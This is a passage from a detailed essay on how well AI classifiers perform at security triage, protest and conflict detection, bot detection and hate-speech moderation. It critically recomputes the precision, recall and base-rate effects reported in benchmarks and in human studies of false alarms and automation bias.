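Some well-known tests of AI in security measure knowledge rather than classification. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write multiple-choice questions from more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers. One question is which document gives the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography. Of the 25 models they tested, GPT-4o scored highest on the 2,000-question version, with 91.25%. Experienced security workers averaged 72.24%.

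These two figures come from different tests. The people answered only 80 questions, from memory. GPT-4o got 96.25% of those right, and the best participant got 88.75%. The human average covers 19 people, some with as little as a year's experience, though the individual scores in the paper actually average about 75%. Nine beginners averaged 47%, and the researchers disqualified two more participants for using GPT-3.5.

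The researchers' method of checking the questions may have raised some models' scores. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral to check each answer, and experts then reviewed the questions whose answers the models had marked as wrong. If a model made the same mistake as the answer key, the question could stay in the test and the model's wrong answer could count as correct. The three highest scorers on the 2,000-question version were GPT-4o, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo. The effect is probably small, since Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that only 2% to 3% of the questions in the largest version are still faulty. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) uses the 500-question version because the larger ones lacked the same human validation.

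An analyst can look up which document covers elliptic curve cryptography, but triage depends on judging whether an article contains enough new and usable information to be worth someone's time. GPT-4o was also tested on this judgement and did far worse.

### 488 articles from Microsoft's analysts

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, objected that analysts almost never identify an attacker by answering multiple-choice questions. They built their benchmark from the daily work of the company's threat-intelligence team. Software collects articles from the web, and the analysts reject those without usable information, prioritise the rest, search for more material and write a report. Analysing one incident typically takes several hours.

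The triage test used 488 articles that experts had already assessed. A model had to accept articles that gave valid, actionable information about a threat and its target, enough to help identify the attacker or the cause, and reject the rest. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on security data, including articles that analysts triaged in 2024. Each model did the task once with short descriptions of the articles and once with the full text.

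The paper gives precision and recall, from which a reader can infer the counts. GPT-4o's recall on descriptions was 98.99%, which is 98 out of 99, and o3-mini's was 90.91%, which is 90 out of 99. All the other recall figures also fit 99 relevant articles. They would fit 198 too, but GPT-4o's precision of 35.90% would then mean that it had accepted 546 articles, more than the test contained. With 99 relevant articles, it accepted 98 / 0.3590 ≈ 273. The same calculation gives the rest of this table, so all its counts are inferred:

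| Model | Input | Accepted | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | – | 488 | 0 | 389 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Description | 273 | 1 | 175 | 36% |
| o3-mini | Description | 226 | 9 | 136 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Description | 286 | 2 | 189 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Description | 279 | 2 | 182 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Full article | 326 | 0 | 227 | 30% |
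| o3-mini | Full article | 242 | 7 | 150 | 38% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Full article | 357 | 2 | 260 | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Full article | 334 | 0 | 235 | 30% |

GPT-4o sorted the articles less well when given their full text. It found one more relevant article but also accepted 52 more irrelevant ones, and it processed more than three times as much text. A long article probably contains some detail that looks actionable even when the article as a whole is useless.

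GPT-4o accepted 99% of the relevant descriptions and 45% of the irrelevant ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an article is relevant by only 2.2. In the Twitter study, a "yes" from GPT-4 multiplied the odds by about 42. GPT-4o is the newer model, so the difference must come mainly from the task. GPT-4 had to identify tweets about a particular subject, and many of the irrelevant tweets were unrelated to it. Most of the articles that reach Microsoft's team are probably about security, and GPT-4o has to judge which ones an analyst could use.

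### Does this save any work?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models accept too many articles, which may increase analysts' workload. The effect on workload depends on what the team would do without the model and what happens to an article after the model accepts it.

Suppose analysts currently read all 488 descriptions at two minutes each, which takes about 16 hours. GPT-4o would discard 215 descriptions and save about seven of those hours, but lose one relevant article. Discarding 215 at random would lose about 44 relevant ones. The saving is useful even though nearly two-thirds of the remaining descriptions are irrelevant.

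If the team stopped doing its own triage and sent every accepted article straight to full analysis, at three hours each, the 175 irrelevant articles would waste 525 hours, or about 66 working days. GPT-4o would therefore be useful as a filter before human triage but a poor replacement for it.

The more selective o3-mini accepts 39 fewer irrelevant descriptions than GPT-4o but misses eight more relevant ones. It is the better choice only if missing a relevant article is less than about five times as bad as reading an irrelevant one.

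These estimates assume that the 488 articles are typical of what the team collects. The recall estimate is also uncertain because only 99 of the articles were relevant. Finding 98 of them is compatible with a true recall of between about 95% and almost 100%.

### Priorities and fine-tuning

After accepting an article, a model had to give it a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (the kind of threat does not exist). The priority depends on the type of threat and the type of target, which the analysts combine in a grid. For example, a phishing campaign against a whole industry gets 1, and a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency on one company's computers gets 3.

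GPT-4o matched the analysts' score 57% of the time. Its average deviation was about half a level, and it tended to underestimate urgency if Chen and colleagues calculated deviation as the model's score minus the analysts'. Some of these errors may be avoidable if a team asks the model only for the type of threat and the target, then has ordinary software read the priority from the grid. The analyst could then also see which of the two the model got wrong.

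Fine-tuning GPT-4o raised the match on descriptions from 57% to 60%. If these percentages refer to the 99 relevant articles, the gain is about three articles, which could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned model also accepted 14 more irrelevant descriptions and missed one more relevant one. The training data covered many tasks besides triage, such as answering questions and writing database queries, so a classifier trained only on the analysts' decisions might have done better.

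Fine-tuning had mixed effects on later steps. When searching the web for more about an incident, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages with new information and the fine-tuned version found 0.4. Fine-tuning also appeared to improve GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers, raising their relevance score from 1.5 to 4.0 out of 5. However, the fine-tuned model's scores on all six criteria are within 0.001 of o3-mini's. Two different models are very unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of scores may be a copying mistake.

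The team also uses a system called the Threat Research Agent, in which an LLM searches and drafts, other software checks technical details against outside databases, and analysts correct the result. One analyst said the draft included an important fact the analyst had missed after reading several articles: many routers from one manufacturer shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password. The measured gains are less clear, because the paper's text gives a 26-percentage-point increase in precision for technical traces of an attack, such as malicious web addresses, but its table shows increases of about two to five points.

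### Newer models

Much stronger models have replaced all four that Chen and colleagues tested, and a current one might reject far more of the 389 irrelevant articles. Published tests of more recent models mostly cover related tasks. *A SoK for SoCs*, for instance, tests Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not on triage. Kurniawan and colleagues tested triage in October 2026, but used small or old models.

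The closest comparison comes from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can tell real security alerts from false ones. These alerts are warnings from software that monitors a network. On 50 real and 50 false alerts, GPT-5 was 98% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 96% and GPT-4o-mini 75%. On another set of five real and 30 false alerts, GPT-5 scored 97% and Claude 89%. GPT-4o-mini scored 51%, less than it would have scored by calling every alert false.

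Claude's precision was 93% on the balanced set but 57% on the other, where four of the seven alerts it flagged were real.

GPT-5 classed none of the 80 false alerts in the two sets as real, so it is clearly much better than GPT-4o-mini at this task. But with so few false alerts, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. That would be far too high for a queue of thousands in which real alerts are rare.

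### 74 studies and no common benchmark

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no open benchmark used across the field. Research groups devised their own metrics, which other groups did not adopt. Only one study measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made things up. The rate was 4%, on a private collection of documents and under favourable conditions. Studies with human evaluators were small, with ten participants in two of the main examples.

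The review rests on less evidence than its total of 74 studies suggests. Palmieri and colleagues chose the studies by expert judgement, analysed only 48 in full, and included 14 on unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. They also misreport individual studies. They compare GPT-4o's score on 2,000 CyberMetric questions with people's score on 80, and wrongly describe all 30 participants as experts. They say the chatbot study found a 25% gap in naming entities, but Shafee and colleagues measured a much larger gap. The 25% figure resembles one that Shafee and colleagues quote from earlier research on other tasks.

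Still, the tests above fit the finding about benchmarks. Relevant items made up 13%, 35% and 62% of three Twitter datasets, and 20% of the items at Microsoft. Depending on the test, "relevant" meant related to security, naming a specific threat, or useful for an investigation. Because of these differences, an F1 score of 0.94 on one test can't be compared with 0.83 on another.

A common benchmark would make it easier to tell which of two models is better. It would be less helpful for predicting how many false alarms a team will get, because the team's data would still differ from the benchmark's.

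### Attacks and controls

The same problem arises when a team decides which sources to collect from. If the team looked back at past attacks and counted how often each source had published something related, a source that reports every possible danger would score highly.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) compares 54 confirmed cyberattacks on power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024 with 12 controls. The controls were mostly serious software flaws in equipment that such organisations use, for which nobody publicly reported any operational damage within 180 days. For each case and control, the researchers checked which public sources had published something linked to it, for instance through the same flaw, malware or attacker.

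| Source | Attacks covered (of 54) | Controls covered (of 12) | Precision in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' published research | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| US-CERT alerts (US government) | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| ICS-CERT advisories on industrial equipment | 4 | 8 | 33% |

An entry in the National Vulnerability Database is valuable to someone who has to repair software, but it is little evidence that an attack is coming. Judged on the attacks alone, the database seems only slightly less useful than the US-CERT alerts, but it also covered 11 of the 12 controls, the events that led to no known attack. The choice of controls partly explains this result, because most of them are known software flaws, which the database exists to list. It might have done much better if the controls had been false rumours of attacks.

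Emeksiz and colleagues point out that the precision figures apply only to this mix of 54 attacks and 12 controls. Security companies covered 78% of the attacks and 33% of the controls, so coverage multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.3. If only one in 100 such events led to an attack, precision would be about 2% instead of 91%.

Twelve controls are also very few. US-CERT covered none of them, but it could still cover as many as 22% of all such harmless events, and an alert would then raise the odds of an attack only slightly. The evidence is stronger for several sources together. Six sources, including US-CERT and two public malware collections, together covered 31 of the attacks and none of the controls. If these sources had no connection with attacks, the probability of such a result would be about 1 in 6,000.

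Together, the security companies and US-CERT covered 93% of the attacks. The researchers included an attack only if a public source had published something linked to it by the day it happened, so the 93% is not a detection rate. They also counted publications that appeared after an attack, although leaving those out changed the results only modestly.

The links depend on hindsight. Security companies published reports on the criminal group DarkSide 270 days and 16 days before the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Both reports count as signals because investigators later identified DarkSide as the attacker. An analyst who read them at the time would have learned that the group was active, but not that it would attack this company.

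### Building a test from the team's own queue

A balanced dataset is in effect a case-control study. Testers choose how many relevant and irrelevant items to include, so they can measure recall and the false-positive rate but have to find the base rate elsewhere. This design makes good use of rare targets if the irrelevant items come from the same source as the team's daily material. The Microsoft articles also have labels that record a decision the analysts had to make, which is a further advantage.

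The team working on the Polish grid could combine these designs by running a classifier on 100 articles that the team found useful last year and 400 drawn at random from those it read and rejected. If the classifier flags 90 of the useful articles and 40 of the rejected ones, its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. At the team's base rate of 5%, precision is about 32%, or roughly 26% to 40% allowing only for uncertainty in the false-positive rate. That estimate is precise enough to plan staffing, and the team can repeat the test in an afternoon whenever a new model comes out.

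The recall figure calls for more caution, because the test contains none of the articles that the team's earlier tools missed. A new model that could find those articles would not score higher on recall for doing so.

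## Tests across languages, places and time

The team working on the Polish grid can test a classifier on last year's articles. But if the team also has to cover Romania, or if saboteurs switch from arson to drones, that test may no longer predict how well the classifier will do. Researchers study this problem with transfer tests, in which they train a model on one country, language or period and test it on another.

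### From India to China

Political scientists often study protests by counting them in newspaper reports, and many would like software to find the reports. *Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to build classifiers that do this. The teams trained their classifiers on 3,429 English-language articles from Indian news sites. The organisers then tested the classifiers on 686 more articles from India and 1,800 English-language articles from China.

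| Classifier | F1, India | F1, China |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with the best overall average | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Neural network from LevelUp Research | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Organisers' simple linear model | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The last two classifiers performed equally well in India, but their scores differed by 16 points in China. Testing them only on Indian articles could not have shown which one to use abroad.

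Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of protest articles in the Chinese data, not from differences in language or politics. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), which uses the same data, reports that 22% of the Indian articles were about protests but only 5% of the Chinese ones. A classifier with precision and recall of 81% in India would have a false-positive rate of about 5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate in China, its precision would fall to 44% and its F1 score to 0.57. The best network scored 0.63, so it may have recognised protests about as well in China as in India. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the linear model, which scored only 0.49, so that model probably did get worse at telling protests from other news.

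These estimates depend on how each classifier balanced precision and recall, and the results table gives only F1. (The organisers describe the scores as averages over both categories. One team's score of 0.02 on Chinese sentences would be almost impossible on that definition, so they are probably scores for the protest category alone.)

Differences in vocabulary are the most obvious reason a classifier really does perform worse in a new setting. *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of "bandh", an Indian word for a general strike, and "classrooms empty", a phrase used in one report to convey a teachers' strike. On randomly chosen articles, the best results from four published keyword lists were 68% precision and 80% recall. A BERT model fine-tuned on Indian articles transferred fairly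 well, with F1 scores of 0.89 in India, 0.85 in South Africa and 0.82 in China.

The same researchers used imperfect classifiers to collect training data from new sources. They ran at least three and kept every article that any of them flagged. This raised the share of protest articles from about 5% to about 70% and lost only about 3% of the protests. The 3% figure is much less certain because it comes from a check of 200 discarded articles.

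### Languages without training data

Later contests added more languages. In *Extended Multilingual Protest News Detection* (Hürriyetoğlu, Uca and colleagues, 2022), teams had training articles only in English, Portuguese and Spanish. In the other languages, the best F1 scores (out of 100) were 84 for Turkish, 83 for Mandarin, 81 for Hindi and 80 for Urdu. The best English score was 82, despite far more training data. The models had already been trained on general text in many languages, so they could apply what they learned from English articles to Turkish ones.

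The best scores, however, do not show the large differences between teams. One team scored 81 in English but 57 in Hindi. Another had the lowest English score, 77, and the second-highest Hindi score, 80. An analyst who picked a model for Hindi by its English score could easily have picked the wrong one.

Scores also fell when the source of the articles changed, even within a language. The 2022 test combined the previous year's articles with new ones from another collection. A team that entered both years' tests scored 3 to 7 points lower on the combined set in English, Portuguese and Spanish, though it may not have used identical models.

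A new investigation often brings new categories too. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (Hürriyetoğlu, Piskorski and colleagues, 2021) summarises a related contest in which the best system scored 83.9% at sorting short texts into 25 types of event. The best score fell to 79.7% when the organisers added three types with no training examples, and to 77.1% when they added two more.

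*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on news of protests and armed conflict in 20 languages. The labels came from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a nonprofit whose regional experts record such events. Given only written instructions, GPT-4o identified the type of event with an average F1 score of 79.6. Its scores in Dutch, its best language, and Burmese, its worst, were 19 points apart. The gap was 40 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 61 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 24 in Somali. The more accurate models were also more consistent across languages, and current models have probably narrowed the gap further.

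A high score can also mean that the task is easy in that language. Nearly all the Korean articles were about peaceful protests, so a program that always answered "peaceful protest" would score 98.8. The best trained model scored 99.6, and GPT-4o scored only 85.6. In Arabic, where the events were much more varied, always giving the most common answer would score 15.8.

Semnani and colleagues also trained a model to extract each event's type, details and participants. It scored 78.4 overall when trained on all 20 languages and 64.0 when trained only on the English articles. Its score in English hardly changed, so testing only in English would not have revealed the drop.

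GPT-4o beat all the trained models at naming event types in Burmese, Somali and Hebrew, so trained models are not always the better choice for rare languages. But good results in one language don't guarantee good results in a related one. *POLAR* (2025), a test of models that detect polarised posts, found strong results in Chinese and much weaker ones in Burmese. The language of the instructions may also matter. In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (2025), LLMs generally labelled posts about human rights violations more accurately when prompted in Russian than in English.

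### How data drift

A classifier can also become less accurate over time, even when analysts keep using it in the same country. Several kinds of change cause this drift, and each calls for a different response.

- The *base rate* may change, for example if sabotage becomes more common. The team can correct the scores with Bayes' rule and keep the model.
- The *material* may change while the definition stays the same, for example when a new armed group appears. The old training examples are still correct, but the team needs new ones.
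- The *meaning* may change, so that the same words deserve a different label. "Gammon" used to mean only ham, but it has become a political insult in Britain. Some of the old examples are now misleading, and the team has to relabel or drop them.

Semnani and colleagues trained models on events from January to March 2024 and tested them on events from the following ten months. Of the groups and other participants in the later articles, 44% had not appeared in the training data. The best trained model scored 84.5 at identifying participants it had seen in training and 12.6 at identifying new ones. Some of the new ones were harder to identify, since a GPT-4o system that hadn't trained on any of these articles also fell from 48.9 to 20.0. The trained model's overall score was still 82.7 because new participants came up so rarely, but an analyst may be looking for a new participant, such as a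 newly formed militia.

*HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which looks like severe drift.

Most of that fall probably comes from a drop in the share of posts that were hateful. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, never labelled any post as hateful, yet its F1 score for non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. That implies that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the test to about 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's two scores imply that its recall was about 80% in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Its precision fell from about 73% to 48% in 2022, mostly because there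 were fewer hateful posts. All the posts predate GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the test doesn't show how well an LLM handles language that appears after its training.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new words. They took 341 pairs of sentences that differed in only one word or phrase, with one sentence in each pair using a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences had the same meaning, so they should have received the same label. GPT-4o labelled them differently in 9% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 in 15%, and Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting abusive comments, in only 3%.

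Models that ranked highly on four standard hate-speech benchmarks did not rank highly in either experiment. The correlations were mostly slightly negative, but with only 20 models the true values could easily be zero.

### New disasters

Emergencies leave little time to label new examples, so relief agencies would benefit from a classifier that works on disasters that were not in its training data. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six LLMs on 15,160 tweets from 19 earthquakes, hurricanes, wildfires and floods. The GPT models did best on earthquakes, with F1 scores of up to 0.76, and worst on floods, where none exceeded 0.70. All six models did better on disasters in English-speaking countries.

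Requests for help, the most urgent messages, were among the hardest to classify. GPT-4o labelled 24% of them as reports of rescue, volunteering or donations, often because it confused a call for volunteers with volunteering already under way. A relief agency that read only the "urgent needs" queue would miss the mislabelled requests. Adding labelled examples to the prompt brought little consistent improvement.

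In *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024) found that LLMs assigned humanitarian categories more accurately when the prompt named the disaster. However, including the name generally made them worse at deciding whether a post was informative.

### Dialect, quotation and coded speech

Even within one language and period, a classifier can make more mistakes about some people than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same bias in all five.

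Much of the bias came from the labels. People were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. A classifier that learned the original labels would score well on an ordinary test, because its biased answers would match the biased labels used to score it.

Newer tests suggest the problem has persisted. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used BERT model, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Ghimire points out that the effect on users depends on the threshold for flagging a post. If the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.09, a system with a threshold of 0.5 may flag very few extra posts.

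*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during the training of LLMs. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for African American texts. This gap is smaller than in the older studies, but the task is also different.

Quotation and satire cause false alarms for a related reason. A journalist who quotes a threat, a victim who reports one and a comedian who mocks one may all use the same words as the person who made it. A bag-of-words model can hardly tell them apart. An LLM can use the surrounding text, but a short post may not contain enough of it, and a screenshot may cut it off. Coded speech leads to missed threats instead, because the words look harmless to outsiders. A team can test for both errors by collecting matched examples, such as a threat and a news report that quotes it, and measuring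 the error rate for each kind separately.

### Soldiers and rebels

For conflict monitoring, it matters whether a classifier makes different mistakes about governments and their opponents. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave four small LLMs 1,000 ACLED event descriptions from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Half involved state forces and half involved other armed groups. The models had to assign each event to one of six categories, including battles and violence against civilians.

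Google's Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians, but labelled none of the 362 real attacks on civilians as battles. A count of such attacks based on its labels would be too high. Another model, Mistral, was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise an attack on civilians in Nigeria if state forces had carried it out.

Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. These were 94% to 97% accurate, compared with 62% to 79% for the other models, and made few one-sided errors between battles and attacks on civilians. Muki and Owolabi still consider them biased, because in Nigeria they assigned violence against civilians to state forces about 31 points less often than to other groups. But a model that is 97% accurate can differ only slightly from the ACLED labels, so most of that gap must already be in the labels. The gap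 may reflect what the groups did, or how ACLED and its sources recorded it.

Loaded wording also changed the LLMs' answers. Adding "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed the label in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for neutral changes. The largest effect, a 67% change after adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon, is based on only six cases. Some changes may be reasonable, since an "unprovoked" attack is less likely to be a battle. The trained models' labels changed much less often, but these models were trained on ACLED's own descriptions and might do worse on a partisan newspaper.

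### Ordinary accounts labelled as bots

Many studies have tried to estimate how much of a political debate on Twitter came from bots, or automated accounts. Most used Botometer, a classifier that gives each account a score between 0 and 1 based on more than 1,000 features. Researchers often counted every account that scored above 0.5 as a bot.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran Botometer on accounts that clearly belonged to real people or organisations:

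| Group | Date of test | Labelled as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 18% |
| UN Women staff | May 2019 | 22% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 36% |

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's result for Congress improved because its makers had added members' accounts to the training data. If so, the improvement is little evidence that Botometer became more accurate on other accounts. Botometer also missed 61% of the real bots in one public collection.

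Gallwitz and Kreil then checked real accounts that Botometer had flagged. An earlier study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. When they repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 52%. They examined 109 of these accounts and found no bots. Over a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough to get a high score. Their best guess was that the parties had no bot followers at all, but finding none in 109 accounts is also compatible with almost 3% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,400, being bots.

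Gallwitz and Kreil took their other sample from a study of tweets about vaccines, whose authors shared the list of flagged accounts. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many of these belonged to doctors and scientists, and others to people who had shared an appeal for a sick dog. The remaining five were automated but harmless, so precision was about 4%. Botometer had flagged only 3.8% of the accounts in that study, so even a low false-positive rate produced a list made up almost entirely of people.

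The classifier also transferred poorly from English to German. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for distinguishing American politicians from bots and 0.77 for German politicians. When bots made up 15% of accounts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.79 for the Americans and 0.30 for the Germans.

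Botometer's makers had warned against this use of the scores. Their website, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser quote, calls it "tempting to set some arbitrary threshold" but "probably not the best way" to think about a score. They also offered a second score that assumed 15% of accounts were bots, and later added a warning about inactive accounts. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, notes that newer versions used methods meant to work better on unfamiliar accounts, but that the difficulty remained. It recommends labelling some accounts from the debate under study and training a classifier on them. This is sound advice, but following it loses much of the convenience of a ready-made tool.

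### When someone tries to fool the classifier

Adversaries can also change the data deliberately to evade a classifier. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser point out that people who run bots adapt them to the newest detection methods, so detection often lags behind. In the experiments with new and loaded words, small changes in wording could alter a label even though nobody was trying to avoid detection.

Detectors of forged photographs, videos and recordings have the same problem. A detector of synthetic media is a classifier trained on real and generated examples, and it may learn the faint traces that particular generators leave, while a newer generator can leave different ones. Material that circulates online has usually been compressed, cropped or screenshotted, which can erase those traces or make a real photograph look altered.

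Suppose that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% on its original test set, and that 1% of the images a team collects are forged. If those rates held for the collected images, the detector's precision would be 16%. If recall fell to 70% and the false-positive rate rose to 10% on circulating images, precision would be under 7%. A low score would not prove that an image is genuine, and the detector would not catch a real photograph with a false caption because the image itself is not forged.

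Machine-written text can mislead a team even if every article is classified correctly. An LLM can retell one false story about a substation fire in forty different ways, so the software that removes duplicates may miss the copies. Detecting machine-written text would only partly solve this, because honest publishers also use LLMs to translate and edit. Tracing each report to its original source is slower, but it can help establish whether anyone saw the fire.

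A transfer test can measure how well a classifier performs after a change that has already happened, such as a new country or a later year, but not how an adversary will respond to the classifier, because that response comes after the test. For example, someone who can see which posts a platform removes can keep rewording a message until it stays up. A team can get some idea of the risk by asking colleagues to write messages that the classifier should catch but doesn't. The team should repeat this after each retraining, since a fix for one kind of wording may not work on others.

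## Experiments and interviews with people who review the flags

Axelsson predicted that security staff would soon ignore a system with too many false alarms, but he had no experiments with them to support this. Later researchers tested how people judge security alarms, emails and news articles. Analysts have also described in interviews what makes a flag useful to them.

### Queues with more false alarms

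In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington to act as junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities in less time than the journey would take, such as Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. The cause may be a stolen password, or the user may have connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a connection comes from. Participants saw details such as the number of failed logins, consulted a short guide, and decided whether a senior analyst should investigate.

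Each participant judged 50 alarms, of which 25 (50%) were false in one group and 43 (86%) were false in the other. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right. They excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 51 participants.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
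| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not.

Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real alarms may have become better at recognising false ones. But precision would have been lower in the second group even if both groups were equally good at this. In the first group, real and false alarms were equally common, so a precision of 0.80 means that a decision to escalate multiplied the odds of a real alarm by 4. In the second group, the odds were 7 to 43 before any decision. Multiplying them by 4 gives 28 to 43, or a precision of 0.39. The same calculation using the first group's average recall and accuracy gives 0.31. The measured precision was 0.33, which is between these two estimates.

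Both groups decided about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. Their averages imply that the group with more false alarms wrongly escalated about 23% of them, and the other group 28%. So there is no sign that seeing more false alarms made people worse at judging each alarm.

The longer time is the more reliable finding, because both groups judged the same number of alarms. Part of the difference may still come from the mix of real and false alarms, if people take longer to dismiss a false alarm than to recognise a real one. The mix would explain the whole difference only if a false alarm took about 24 seconds and a real one about 8. The cause hardly matters for planning shifts, because the first group found about 21 real alarms in 13 minutes and the second found six in 19, so the second group spent almost five times as long per real alarm found.

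The evidence on recall is weaker because each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms. The second group's average recall was 69%, compared with 78% in the first, though the medians were close. Layman and Roden also cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails when only 1% were malicious, which is closer to the rate in most triage.

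Axelsson's prediction remains largely untested, because the participants had to answer every alarm and finished within an hour. An officer can stop opening alarms after months in which nearly all of them were false.

### When the model misses the target

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, examines how people respond to a machine's misses as well as its false alarms. About 1,400 people took part in five online experiments. Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants decided whether one of them was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L. Without help, people found about 74% of the Ts and classified 80% of the pictures correctly.

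In the other four experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, without a model, to control the number and kind of errors. They told participants that the boxes might be wrong.

The boxes helped overall. The benefit was clear when the model was good, but a mediocre model may add little. In the second experiment, people classified 87% of the pictures correctly when the boxes were right half the time, and 97% when they were right 95% of the time. Unlike the first experiment, it used only workers with a record of high-quality results, so some of this gain may come from better participants. The last three experiments dropped that requirement, and people classified 80% to 91% of the pictures correctly with a model that was 70% accurate, and 91% to 95% with one that was 90% accurate.

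When the model missed a T, people using the model were less likely to find it than people working alone. In the second experiment, people using the model found 66% of these Ts when it was 70% accurate and 52% when it was 90% accurate. In the later experiments they found between 19% and 51%, depending on the conditions. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Response times suggest that many people searched the unmarked pictures, but not thoroughly enough.

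False alarms were easier to catch, because people only had to look at the letter in the box. In the second experiment, people caught 97% of them with an 80% accurate model and 89% with a 90% accurate one. The drop between the least and most accurate models was statistically significant, and Matzen and colleagues attribute it to complacency. But people with the most accurate model each saw only two pictures with false alarms, and later experiments didn't clearly show the same pattern. When most of the errors were false alarms, people caught more of them with a 90% accurate model than with a 70% accurate one. The evidence that people have difficulty with missed targets is much stronger, since this appeared in all four experiments with boxes.

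When people were given general advice to look out for the model's errors, the share they found of the Ts the model had missed rose from 20–30% to 35–41%. Advice to watch specifically for missed Ts made no clear difference. People did rather better, finding 36–51%, when the instructions stressed that they must correctly identify every picture *without* a T, which seems to have made them search the unmarked pictures more carefully.

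The participants earned two dollars each and had little reason to try hard. The simulated misses were no harder to see than the other Ts. A real classifier probably misses items that are hard for people too, such as a threat that contains no familiar words. In ordinary triage, nobody sees the unflagged items, so the experiments are most relevant to a team that shows its analysts everything, along with the model's label, and expects them to catch what the model missed.

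### Phishing emails with planted errors

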